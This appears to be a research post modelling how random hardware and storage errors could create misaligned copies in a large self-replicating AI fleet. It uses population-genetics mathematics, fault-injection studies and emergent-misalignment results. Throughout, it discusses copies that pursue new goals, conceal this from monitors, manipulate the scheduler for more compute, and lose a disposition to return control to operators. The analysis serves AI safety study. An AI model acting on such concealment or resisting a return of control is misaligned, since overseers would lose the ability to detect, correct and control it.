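| Share of checking machines that are faulty | 3.5 × 10^-5 | Alibaba's measurement of processors in service |
| Chance that a faulty machine approves a bad copy | 10^-8 to 1 | Guess, from the range of error rates in ByteDance's defective GPUs |
| Share of checking failures with a common cause | 0 or 1 in 1,000 | Guess |

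The result depends mainly on how the fleet makes and checks its copies:

| Copying method | Heritable errors per copy per generation |
|---|---|
| Write a new file to disk, with no check | 10^-2 |
| Clone a running copy, memory included, with no check | 1.5 × 10^-5 |
| Write a new file, and have one machine check its hash | 3.5 × 10^-15 to 3.5 × 10^-7 |
| Have two machines check, with independent failures | 10^-27 to 10^-11 |
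| Have two machines check, with one failure in 1,000 shared | 3.5 × 10^-18 to 4 × 10^-10 |

For example, the upper figure for a single checker is the chance that a new file contains an error (0.01) times the chance that the checker is faulty (3.5 × 10^-5), assuming that a faulty checker approves everything. The lower figure applies if a faulty checker approves only one bad file in a hundred million.

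The unchecked rows rest mostly on measurements from other settings. CERN's disks are almost twenty years old, and disk quality matters too. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that cheaper drives in another study corrupted data at ten times the rate of more expensive ones. ByteDance measured GPUs that were training models, not running or copying them. Particle strikes might also become more common. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes proposals to put data centres in space, where there is more radiation.

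For fleets that check their copies, the estimated corruption rates depend much more on guesses than on measurements. Nobody has measured the chance that a faulty machine approves a bad copy, and the guesses span eight orders of magnitude. The assumption about shared failures is almost as important. If two checkers share one failure in a thousand, their most optimistic rate rises from about 10^-27 to 3.5 × 10^-18, a factor of about three billion. None of the rows includes an original that was already damaged or a bug that corrupts both the file and its check, so the true rates could be higher.

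These rates cover all heritable errors, so to get u we would have to multiply them by the fraction that change the goal. With two checkers that share one failure in a thousand, u would equal 10^-20 if that fraction were somewhere between one in 350 and one in about 36 billion. The reference value is therefore possible for a carefully run fleet, but present data are also consistent with many other values.

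More data of the same kind would not settle the matter soon. If a fleet recorded no errors in D copy-days, its operators could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 3/D. ByteDance's 35 million GPU-hours are about 1.5 million GPU-days, so even a record with no errors would have shown only that the rate was below about 2 × 10^-6 per GPU-day. To confirm a rate of 10^-20 directly, the reference fleet would have to run for about 800,000 years without a goal-changing error. Engineers can reach such low rates only by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, which again assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

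An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors occur separately or all at once. In a fleet of a trillion copies, a rate of 10^-12 per copy per day could mean that one copy is corrupted every day, or that a software bug alters every copy at once about every 2.7 billion years. The fixation formulas describe only errors that occur separately. If a bug gives every copy the same new goal, the variant is fixed from the first day, whatever its selection coefficient.

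## What random weight errors do to behaviour and goals

Most heritable errors would not produce a working copy with another goal. An altered copy can fall into one of four classes:

| Class | How the altered copy behaves |
|---|---|
| No effect | It does the same work for the same goal |
| Degraded | It keeps its goal but makes more mistakes |
| Broken | It crashes or produces gibberish |
| Competent but differently motivated | It works well and pursues another goal |

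Only the last class contains defecting variants. The *target size*, τ, is the share of heritable errors that fall in it. If μ is the rate of heritable errors per copy per generation, then

u = μ × τ

The boundaries between the classes are not sharp. For example, a copy that has only stopped refusing dangerous requests has lost a restraint but has not clearly gained a goal. The target size also depends on how the fleet stores its weights and which errors occur. If the weights are stored in an encrypted archive, nearly every storage error produces a broken copy.

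### Where the error falls

Many models store each weight in a two-byte format called float16, which works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the digits. If a weight is 0.02, flipping the bit for its last digit changes it to about 0.01999, and flipping the top bit of its exponent changes it to about 1,311. In bfloat16, another two-byte format with a longer exponent, flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 7 × 10^36.

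Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how the position of a flipped bit affects Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model. They flipped single bits in its intermediate results while it answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. The model got 84 percent right without a fault, 63 percent when the flip hit the top exponent bit, and at least 80 percent when it hit any other position. Flips at random positions left it at 82.7 percent, which is what we would expect if the top exponent bit accounted for the whole loss and the other fifteen positions made no difference on average.

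The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs in the network. Errors in the early and middle layers did little harm because later layers partly corrected them, whereas errors in the last three or four layers consistently lowered accuracy. Some models contain a *router*, a small component that selects which parts of the network handle each token. A single error in the router can badly damage the output, but a random error would usually fall elsewhere because the router holds less than 0.1 percent of the weights.

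### What fault-injection experiments found

These results come from *fault injection*, in which researchers deliberately corrupt a value and compare the output with a clean run. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers where a GPU keeps the numbers it is working on. Huang and colleagues also flipped bits in the weights, and repeated each test ten times per question on 13 question sets.

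| Experiment | Models | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues, one flipped register bit | Six, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights | 4,000 runs per model | 78.3% unchanged, 21.7% crashed or gave different output |
| Chai and colleagues, eight flipped register bits | The same six | 4,000 runs per model | 14.4% unchanged, 85.6% crashed or gave different output |
| Huang and colleagues, one flipped bit in a weight | Three, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights | Ten per question | Accuracy down 1.5 percentage points on average |
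| Huang and colleagues, two flipped bits in one weight | Phi-3.5-mini | Not stated separately | Accuracy 61.9%, against 64.0% with one flip and 65.5% with none |

Chai and colleagues also ran 500 trials for each of several bit positions. Flips among the last digits silently changed the output in less than 1 percent of runs. Flips of the top exponent bit did so in as many as 24 percent of runs in some models. In one case, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

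The register experiments overstate the danger to a stored file, because many of their failures were crashes caused by corrupted memory addresses, and a list of weights contains no addresses. The experiments that flipped bits in weights are a better guide to heritable errors. Those flips mostly had no effect or caused a few more wrong answers.

Accuracy tests would count a copy as undamaged if it had acquired a new goal but still solved school mathematics problems. The closest these experiments came to showing a coherent change of behaviour was a DeepSeek chat model that sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault, but a change of language is not a new goal. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists what a number of fault studies measured: accuracy, how well the model predicts text, crashes, changed outputs and compliance with forbidden requests. Attackers who choose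 which bits to flip can ruin a model or remove its refusals, but their success depends on that choice, so it can't be used to estimate the effects of random flips.

Real errors are often larger than one bit. The simulated GPU faults in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* also turned whole values into zero, infinity or an invalid number. In CERN's disk test, the average error damaged about a quarter of a megabyte, enough to hold roughly 128,000 two-byte weights. If random bits replaced that many float16 weights, about half would have the top exponent bit set, which would almost certainly break the copy. Replacing the same weights with zeros might do much less harm.

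### Random changes to every weight

Other researchers add a small random number to every weight in a model, often in order to improve it. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used this method to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, that is, to train finished models further for particular tasks. The program makes many randomly altered copies, scores each one on the task, and then moves the original model towards the changes that scored well:

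new weights = old weights + α × average of (score × random change)

The program first rescales the scores so the copies can be compared, and α sets the size of the step. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), such work used only about a hundred altered copies per step. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the 2025 results as competitive with reinforcement learning, the usual way to train models by reward.

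This success doesn't mean that random changes often produce better models. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that every altered copy can be worse than its parent even while the parent improves from step to step. The useful information is in the average over many copies. A fleet's scheduler duplicates whole copies and never averages them, so the fleet would be left with the worse ones.

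*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) bears more directly on the target size. Gan and Isola made 1,000 randomly altered versions of each of a range of Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Larger models had a larger share of versions that did better at a given task. On some tasks most random changes helped, but the improved versions tended to get worse at other tasks. Gan and Isola conclude that a large model sits in a "thicket" of experts. They suggest that there might also be thickets of personalities, but they didn't test for them.

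If competent copies with different habits are common near a large model's weights, competent copies with different goals might be less rare than one would guess. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the altered models' gain in accuracy came from trivial changes. When the 50 best of 3,000 altered models voted on school mathematics problems, 12.3 percentage points of their accuracy came from questions that the original had got wrong, and 19 points came from putting a correct answer in the required format.

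Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then got similar gains without changing the weights. They gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, selected the versions that did best on sample questions and let them vote. On 500 mathematics problems, one model's accuracy rose from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent when they altered the weights. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting, though they don't rule out that useful experts lie near the original weights. A corrupted copy in a fleet acts without such a vote, and Gan and Isola found that the single best altered model did much worse than the vote of 50.

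Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) come closest to measuring a target size in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They tested whether random changes would produce particular behaviours, such as answering in a given language or persona. For each of 18 models they tried 300 random changes, kept the 20 that scored best and checked those on new questions. They had already trained each behaviour deliberately and measured how much they could distort the trained change before the behaviour faded. Random search succeeded for 17 percent of the combinations of model and behaviour among the behaviours that tolerated the most distortion, and for none among those that tolerated the least.

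Three behaviours never appeared in any model, with no success in 16,200 attempts. The true success rate could still be as high as about one in 5,000, or higher if the selection step discarded some successes. So target size differs between behaviours, and an experiment of this scale can't detect the small values that matter to the fleet. The searches also altered every weight at once, whereas a storage error alters one weight or one block.

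### Whether errors tend to remove restraints

Breaking a mechanism is usually easier than building one. Developers typically add refusals at the end of training, as a fairly small change to a model that is already capable. Random damage might therefore remove the refusals and leave the capability. If so, counting only the errors that create whole new goals would underestimate how often errors produce dangerous copies.

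In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random noise to the intermediate results of open models as the models answered harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose by up to 27 percent, and the researchers report that step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. But they tested reasoning on a different model, so they never compared refusals and reasoning within one model. The model used for reasoning complied with 71 percent of the harmful requests even without noise. On 15 competition problems, it solved an average of 4 without noise, 3.8 with moderate noise and 0.8 with slightly more. The researchers had also looked for noise levels that changed the safety score while the text remained readable. They found such levels in most of the models, but this doesn't show that random damage usually falls within that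 range. In Qwen2.5 they found no such level, and the model went straight from refusing to producing nonsense or nothing.

Noise in the weights can have a similar effect. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or storing them with fewer bits, made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Other results count against a general bias. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin" around the weights of several models. Small random changes to the weights left the models' refusals as reliable as before, but beyond a certain size, changes removed the refusals abruptly. Larger models had wider basins. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) relies on the same idea that safety stays nearly constant inside the basin and drops sharply at its edge. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*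 (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while changing a random 3 percent had almost no effect.

These findings are compatible if the amount of damage decides the outcome. Slight damage does nothing, and somewhat more may remove refusals before it ruins the model's other abilities. A flipped digit in one of a trillion weights is almost certainly slight damage, unless many such errors build up in one lineage. A block of random bits would probably do more damage than that and break the copy. We therefore think moderate, widespread damage could plausibly bias copies towards losing restraints, but these studies don't establish that ordinary storage errors do.

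A copy that has lost its refusals may just do whatever it is asked, without having gained a new goal. In a fleet, it would be more worrying for a copy to lose a restraint on something it was already inclined to do, such as taking more computing time than the scheduler allots.

### Small changes with broad effects

A deliberate change can broadly alter a model's apparent motives. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

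Later experiments produced the effect with very small additions to a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of how robust the effect is, describes a set-up that freezes the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and trains a *rank-1 adapter* on risky financial advice. The adapter is a grid of corrections to a weight matrix, formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a matrix of 5,000 by 14,000 weights, 19,000 numbers determine all 70 million corrections. Training was also quick in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), where each misalignment run used a somewhat larger adapter and took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single GPU.

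Gröger and colleagues conclude that small changes can be enough because the original model already has the abilities and training mostly selects among them. They trained a single list of numbers for each layer, which the model adds to its intermediate results whatever the input. A model with 1.5 billion weights needs about 43,000 of these numbers. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this method worked as well as an adapter with some 200 times as many. Their evidence was weaker for arbitrary rules that a model couldn't have met before, such as a made-up letter cipher. When they reduced a trained adapter to its constant part, it kept 74 percent of its effect on such rules, compared with 92 percent for simple operations like repeating the last word of the input.

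If motives work the same way, an error could give the copy a new goal just by pushing it towards a pattern left by training, perhaps that of a fictional villain. This makes a larger target size more plausible than if every goal needed its own machinery.

Training's ability to produce a change in behaviour doesn't show how likely a random error is to produce the same change. At each step, training calculates which way to move every number it is allowed to change, and a random error has no such guidance. Gröger and colleagues found that a trained change typically kept at least half its effect when they rotated it by up to 50 degrees. But in a space of 43,000 dimensions, almost all directions are very close to 90 degrees from any given one. The share within 50 degrees is about 10^-4980.

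That figure greatly underestimates the target size, because it counts only changes that resemble one particular solution. Random search found some of the behaviours within 300 attempts, so many quite different changes must produce them. The small size of an adapter can lead to the opposite error, making these behaviours look easier to reach by random weight errors than they are, because a rank-1 adapter changes millions of weights in a coordinated way, while a flipped bit changes one.

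### The missing measurement

None of the studies cited here measures how often random errors produce a copy that is competent and consistently pursues another goal. The target size therefore remains a guess, and the fleet's prospects depend on it as much as on the hardware. The next table combines three possible values with the low and high estimates of heritable errors for two checking machines that share one failure in a thousand. It gives the average wait for a successful defecting line, assuming that every defecting variant has an advantage of 0.001:

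| Target size (τ) | Wait if μ is 3.5 × 10^-18 | Wait if μ is 4 × 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39 million years | 125 days |
| 1 in a million | 390 billion years | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3.9 × 10^15 years | 34 million years |

Researchers could narrow the range by corrupting many copies of a model in the ways storage actually fails, discarding the broken ones, and testing the rest for changes in their goals. If a billion corrupted copies included no defector, they could be 95 percent confident that the target size was below about 3 × 10^-9. This would rule out the first two rows of the table but not the third.

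For single flipped bits in a two-terabyte file, the target size is either zero or at least about 6 × 10^-14, assuming all flips are equally likely. The file has 16 trillion bits, so if flipping just one of them would change the goal, the target size is 1 in 16 trillion. If no single flip would, only larger errors or combinations of errors could produce a defecting copy. Testing a sample of bits couldn't rule out the rest, and a test might miss a defecting copy that worked normally whenever researchers were watching.

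## Defections that need several changes

A defector may need more than one heritable error to succeed. If a copy's only change is a new goal of gathering computing time for itself, monitors detect this and the scheduler gives it fewer successors. A copy that acquires only a habit of giving monitors the expected answers has nothing to conceal, so it works as before and leaves as many successors as other copies. A copy with both changes could gather computing time undetected and leave more successors than a copy with just one. It might also need a third change, such as a way to make the scheduler duplicate it more often.

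Biologists call this situation a *fitness valley* if each change is harmful on its own but the full set is favoured, and a *plateau* if the separate changes don't affect fitness. An *intermediate* is a copy that has only some of the changes. In the example, a line that gets the goal first has to cross a valley, while one that gets the concealment first crosses a plateau. Selection doesn't help the first change to spread in either case.

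### Two routes across

One route is *sequential fixation*, in which the first change drifts until every copy carries it, and the second can then arise in any copy. This is very unlikely in a large fleet, because a neutral variant in a fleet of N copies has a 1/N chance of fixation, and a harmful one has a far smaller chance.

The other route is *stochastic tunnelling*, in which the second change arises in an intermediate while intermediates are still rare. The population goes from all original to all doubly changed without ever consisting entirely of intermediates. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) analysed this route in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* while studying how cells accumulate mutations in cancer.

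Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, worked out the rates for both routes. Let u1 be the rate of the first change, u2 the rate at which intermediates acquire the second, s the advantage of the full set and d the disadvantage of the intermediate. A new line of intermediates then leads to a takeover by tunnelling with a probability of about

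p = (−d + √(d² + 4u2s)) / 2

New lines arise at a rate of Nu1, and multiplying the two gives the takeover rate. It takes a simple form in three regimes:

| Route | When it applies | Takeovers per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling, neutral intermediate | d well below 2√(u2s), N well above 1/√(u2s) | Nu1√(u2s) |
| Tunnelling, harmful intermediate | d well above 2√(u2s), N above about (1/d) × ln(d²/(u2s)) | Nu1u2s/d |
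| Sequential fixation, neutral intermediate | N well below 1/√(u2s) | About u1 |

These results are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They give a finished defector a chance s of taking over, rather than the 2s of the Wright-Fisher model, and they assume that Nu1 is below 1, so that new lines of intermediates are rare. Weissman and colleagues ran 500 simulations per setting, and the results matched their theory well, except for errors of about 30 percent where Nu1 was close to 1. Several of the simulated populations had 100,000 members, so applying the results to a trillion copies relies on the mathematics. *Evolution of resistance and progression to disease during clonal expansion of cancer* states the neutral case as a theorem about the wait for the first doubly changed cell. The rate is Nu1√u2 for populations well above 1/√u2 and well below 1/u1. It does not include s because the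 cell only has to appear.

### Where the square root comes from

A neutral line usually dies out within a few generations. Its chance of lasting T generations is roughly 1/T, but a line that lasts that long typically has about T copies by then. Over its lifetime, such a line totals about T² copy-generations.

Each copy-generation has a chance of u2 × s of producing a doubly changed copy whose line goes on to take over. The singly changed line will therefore probably succeed once T² is about 1/(u2s), which takes 1/√(u2s) generations. The chance that it lasts that long is √(u2s).

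Most successes come from the few lines that, by luck, last a very long time. Doubling T halves the number of lines that last for time T, but quadruples each one's opportunities to acquire the second change.

A harmful line behaves like a neutral one while it has far fewer than 1/d copies, and it almost never grows much beyond 1/d. About a fraction d of lines reach that size, and each of those adds up to about 1/d² copy-generations, so the average over all lines is 1/d. This matches the figure from the mutation-selection balance, and multiplying it by u2s gives u2s/d. The result has no square root because selection ends the line long before the second change becomes likely.

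### Waiting times for a trillion copies

Suppose the fleet has 10^12 copies, the full set of changes has an advantage of 10^-3 and each step has an error rate of 10^-15. This error rate is also illustrative, and is set above the reference rate of 10^-20 so that tunnelling clearly applies. The threshold 1/√(u2s) is then a billion copies. At the reference rate it would be about 300 billion, and the fleet would be only just above it.

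| Changes needed | Intermediates | Takeovers per generation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 2 × 10^-6 | 1,400 years |
| Two | Neutral | 10^-12 | 2.7 billion years |
| Two | Disadvantage of 0.1 | 10^-20 | 2.7 × 10^17 years |
| Three | Neutral | 10^-15 | 2.7 trillion years |
| Three | Disadvantage of 0.1 | 10^-34 | 2.7 × 10^31 years |

In the neutral two-step case, a new line of intermediates starts about every 1,000 days, and one line in a billion succeeds in acquiring the second change. A successful line grows to about a billion copies, or 0.1 percent of the fleet, and lasts roughly two million years before that change arrives. If the intermediates have a disadvantage of 0.1, a successful line has about ten copies and lasts about ten days.

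So if the new goal and the concealment can arise in either order, concealment will almost certainly come first, because that order is 100 million times as likely to lead to a takeover.

Tunnelling also makes a two-step defection much more likely than it would be if both changes had to occur in one copy on the same day. In that case, the takeover rate would be around 10^-21 per generation, a billion times lower than for neutral tunnelling.

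A third neutral change divides the rate by (s/u)^(1/4), or 1,000 here. But three-step tunnelling needs a population well above a trillion, so the fleet is already at the limit of where it works. With four or more neutral changes, the earliest ones would usually have to drift to fixation, and each would add about 1/u generations, or 2.7 trillion years. Each additional harmful step has a much larger effect, multiplying the wait by d/u, or 10^14.

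All these waits are very sensitive to the error rate. If u were 10^-10 per step, the fleet would gain 100 new intermediates a day. Weissman and colleagues' separate formula for populations with that many gives an average wait of about 1,100 years for two changes with a neutral intermediate. If the intermediate had a disadvantage of 0.1, the wait would be 27 million years. At the reference rate of 10^-20, the wait would be on the order of 10^17 years even with a neutral intermediate.

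The table also assumes a single route to a successful defector, but there may be many. Weissman and colleagues argue that double mutations could arrive before single ones because there are so many more of them. For that to happen in the fleet with u at 10^-15, separate two-step neutral routes would have to outnumber one-step routes by about two million to one. A two-terabyte file has about eight trillion times as many pairs of bits as single bits, so there are enough possible routes, but nobody knows what fraction of pairs would work, in genomes or in AI weights. Routes that share a neutral first step also raise the rate less than separate routes do. If any of a million different second changes could complete the same neutral intermediate, the rate would rise only a thousandfold.

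### Removing half-formed defectors

A check that removes a fraction c of the intermediates each day has about the same effect as a disadvantage of c. Removing 10 percent a day therefore turns the neutral case into the harmful one and cuts the takeover rate from 10^-12 to 10^-20. Even a check that removed one intermediate in a million each day would make takeovers a thousand times rarer, because a neutral line needs hundreds of thousands of years or more to become dangerous.

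Intermediates are hard to recognise. A copy that has acquired only concealment still pursues the original goal and answers the monitors' questions correctly, so a behavioural test might miss the change, but comparing the copy's weights with the archive would reveal it.

The takeover rate depends heavily on which machines the check covers, not only on the average removal rate. Suppose 1 percent of the machines never undergo the check, and copies on those machines leave their successors there. The unchecked part of the fleet has ten billion copies, enough for neutral tunnelling, and its takeover rate is 10^-14, a million times the rate for a fleet with 10 percent removal everywhere. If the scheduler moved copies between machines at random every day, no line would stay on the unchecked ones, and the gap would hardly matter. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary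 mechanism* reports a similar effect in simulations. When fitness differences between genetically identical individuals persisted over several generations, they weakened selection against harmful intermediates, and the population crossed the valley faster.

A larger fleet produces more intermediates, so in the tunnelling regimes a tenfold increase in N makes takeovers ten times as frequent. A small effective population size can also be dangerous. If operators copy the whole fleet each day from one randomly chosen running copy, even harmful changes become fixed at a rate of u, so two changes take about 5.5 trillion years. That is 2,000 times slower than neutral tunnelling in the full fleet, but 50,000 times faster than tunnelling with a disadvantage of 0.1. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* finds that the chance of crossing a valley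 doesn't consistently rise or fall with population size.

### Twelve populations and one that used citrate

A long-running experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has measured how long populations can wait for a trait that needs several changes. Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations in 1988. They receive a little glucose each day in a medium that contains about 12 times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use the citrate after about 31,000 generations and became several times larger. None of the other 11 had done so after 70,000 generations (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020, *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*).

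Full use of citrate took at least two steps. A duplicated stretch of DNA switched on a gene for a transporter that brings citrate into the cell, which gave the bacteria a weak ability to use it. A later mutation switched on another transporter and let them use all the citrate. Earlier mutations had also made the ability easier to evolve. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reran the evolution from stored samples. They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 ancestral cells, but bacteria from later generations were more likely to evolve the ability.

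Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, measured how the fitness effect of the first step changed over time. They inserted an equivalent of the duplication into strains from different generations, and had each altered strain compete with an otherwise matching one. Along the lineage that eventually succeeded, the results were:

| Strains from | Effect of the first step on fitness |
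|---|---|
| The ancestor and early generations | +1.7% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% |

Using citrate at first gave a smaller benefit than other mutations that improved growth on glucose, so bacteria with those mutations would have driven the first citrate users extinct. The lineage then acquired mutations that made the first step toward using citrate harmful, which created a real fitness valley. By generation 29,000, further mutations had made that step useful again, and the competing improvements had become smaller. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identify one of the helpful earlier mutations, which had improved growth on acetate.

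The first step was probably favoured by the time it succeeded, so this is not a clear example of tunnelling. It is better evidence that a valley can appear and disappear as other things change. An alteration that makes AI copies work badly today might be harmless after the fleet's next retraining, so operators couldn't measure d once and rely on the result for a million years.

Stronger selection also greatly shortened the wait. In other experiments, researchers starved *E. coli* for days or weeks with citrate available, and strong citrate users appeared within eight weeks instead of about 15 years. Similarly, if a scheduler left copies severely short of computing time, a crude way of getting more time could become an advantage, which would remove the valley.

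### When one step is enough

The long waits in the fleet depend on the assumption that the changes arise separately. Experiments on emergent misalignment make it plausible that a single error could have broad effects, and such an error might give a copy both the new goal and the concealment. With u at 10^-15, one such error for every two million first-step errors would lead to takeovers as often as neutral tunnelling does. For a valley with a disadvantage of 0.1, one for every 200 trillion would match the rate of tunnelling. Storage errors often damage many neighbouring weights together, which makes it harder to treat two changes as independent.

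Exchange between copies could also bring together changes that arose separately, or break up a complete set. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) describes both effects in organisms that recombine their genes.

A designed change doesn't have to cross the valley, because a person or an AI that edits a copy can make every alteration in one session, test the result and release it only when it works. The wait for a takeover then depends on how often someone makes such an edit. If it happened once every thousand years, each time in a single copy with an advantage of 0.001, the wait would average about 500,000 years. A designer who released 5,000 altered copies at once would almost certainly succeed the first time.

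## Drift in goal content that nothing selects or checks

A copy's goal includes dispositions for situations that have never arisen. Suppose the original AI would hand back control of the data centres if its operators asked, but nobody has asked in a million years. A heritable error that reverses this disposition doesn't affect the copy's daily work, so the scheduler duplicates the altered copy as often as any other. Behavioural tests will also miss the change unless they include that request. The variant's selection coefficient is therefore zero, and its spread depends on chance.

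### Why neutral changes accumulate at the error rate

In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura argued that most of the DNA changes that spread through mammal populations are neutral or nearly so. He compared proteins such as haemoglobin across species and found about one replacement every 28 million years in a chain of 100 amino acids. Across a genome of four billion DNA letters, that rate amounts to roughly one replaced letter every two years. Haldane had estimated that selection could replace one gene variant with another only about once in 300 generations, because each replacement requires individuals without the new variant to leave fewer offspring, and a population can sustain only a limited loss of offspring. Kimura concluded that selection was too slow to explain most of the replacements, so drift must have caused them. This view is called the *neutral theory* of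 molecular evolution. Dietrich and Aronson's summary of the paper notes that biologists had paid little attention to drift in the preceding decade.

The rate at which neutral changes accumulate doesn't depend on the size of the population. In a fleet of N copies, Nu new neutral variants arise in each generation, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation:

rate of neutral fixation = Nu × 1/N = u

We can also see this by tracing ancestry backwards. All the copies in a distant future generation will descend from a single copy alive today, whose own line of ancestors runs back through one copy per generation. Each copying step in that line had a chance u of introducing a neutral change. Errors in all the other copies disappeared when their lineages died out, however many copies there were.

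At the reference rate of 10^-20, neutral changes are negligible, since on average one would reach fixation only once every 2.7 × 10^17 years. But the rate might be much higher for unchecked content, because a copy could have thousands of dispositions that nobody tests. If errors altered these dispositions at a combined rate of 10^-10 per copy per generation, each line of descent would accumulate about 36 changes in a billion years.

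### Five billion years or one day

Neutral changes accumulate at the same rate in fleets of any size, but they take much longer to reach every copy in a large fleet. McCandlish and Stoltzfus give about 4N generations for a neutral variant that eventually fixes in organisms with two copies of each gene. For AI copies the figure is 2N generations, or about 5.5 billion years in the reference fleet. This assumes that the fleet is well mixed, meaning a copy's successors can end up on any machine.

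After a billion years, each copy in such a fleet would have about 36 altered dispositions, but different copies would have different ones. The trillion copies would descend from only about six of the founders, and about 70 percent of pairs of copies would have no common ancestor since the fleet began. If there were 10,000 unchecked dispositions, all equally likely to change, each would be altered in less than 0.4 percent of copies on average. A vote of the whole fleet would still give the original answer in nearly every new situation.

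If operators instead make each day's copies from one randomly chosen master, any change in the master reaches the whole fleet in a day. About 36 changes still accumulate in a billion years, but every copy now has the same ones, so a vote among the copies can't correct them.

### Differences too small for selection to act on

An altered disposition might slightly reduce a copy's fitness, for example by making it marginally slower. Tomoko Ohta extended Kimura's theory to slightly harmful changes in 1973, as Sridhar (2020) recounts in *Revisiting Ohta 1973*. Her *nearly neutral theory* implies that selection has little effect on fitness differences smaller than about 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size.

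Kimura's fixation formula shows how quickly selection outweighs drift above that size. A change with a disadvantage of 0.1/Ne becomes fixed about 90 percent as often as a neutral one. At 1/Ne, the figure falls to about 31 percent, and at 10/Ne, only about four such changes become fixed for every 100 million neutral changes that do.

In a fleet with an effective population size (Ne) of a trillion, a change that reduced the number of successors by one in a hundred billion would practically never spread. Goal content can drift freely in such a fleet only if it has almost no effect on copying. But if the way operators choose masters reduces Ne to 100, a change that reduces the number of successors by one in a thousand spreads almost as easily as a neutral one.

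### Mutation bias in the long run

Errors may also be more likely to alter a disposition than to restore it, because there are usually many ways to get something wrong. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* describes a similar effect in genomes. If nothing selects among the possible DNA sequences, a population is equally likely to end up with any of them, and most sequences have a fitness close to the average rather than the maximum.

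Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out how selection and such biases combine over very long periods. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, extended the result to a wide range of population models. The share of time a population spends in each state is proportional to

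(share of time under errors alone) × e^(2Ne × ln(fitness))

This is for the Wright-Fisher model. The exponent is half as large in the Moran model, which replaces one copy at a time.

Suppose a disposition has just two states, original and altered. In the long run, the fleet must switch from original to altered as often as it switches back. Each switching rate is N times an error rate times a chance of fixation. Dividing Kimura's formula for an advantage of s by the same formula for a disadvantage of s gives e^(2(N − 1)s), or nearly e^(2Ns). With Ne in place of N, this gives

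time altered / time original = b × e^(2Ne × s)

where s is the selection coefficient of the altered state, and b is the rate of errors that alter the disposition divided by the rate of errors that restore it. (The same balance explains a result that Sella and Hirsh describe as contrary to nearly neutral theory, that harmful and beneficial replacements are equally frequent in the steady state.)

If errors alter the disposition 1,000 times as often as they restore it, and the altered state has a disadvantage of 0.001, the outcome depends on Ne as follows:

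| Effective population size (Ne) | Share of long-run time in the altered state |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 3,450 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002% |
| 10^12 | About 10^(−869 million) |

Selection outweighs the bias only when 2Ne times the disadvantage exceeds the natural logarithm of b. Because this threshold grows only with the logarithm of b, selection in a large fleet easily outweighs even a very strong bias. Increasing b from a thousand to a billion raises the break-even Ne only from about 3,450 to 10,400.

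But if the disposition has no effect on copying, the exponential equals 1 and the outcome depends only on the bias, whatever the size of the fleet. With b at 1,000, even a fleet of a trillion copies would spend 99.9 percent of its time in the altered state.

That outcome could take a very long time. *Synonymous codon usage and selection on proteins* finds that populations approach the long-run distribution over about 1/u generations. For the fleet, this is 2.7 × 10^17 years at the reference rate, or 27 million years if errors alter this one disposition at a rate of 10^-10. If a fleet lasts much less than 1/u generations, its starting goal matters far more than the bias.

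The formula also assumes that fitness stays constant. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* cautions that Ne can represent the strength of selection only if the properties of the environment are fixed. An untested disposition may have no effect for a million years and then determine the outcome when the operators ask for control back.

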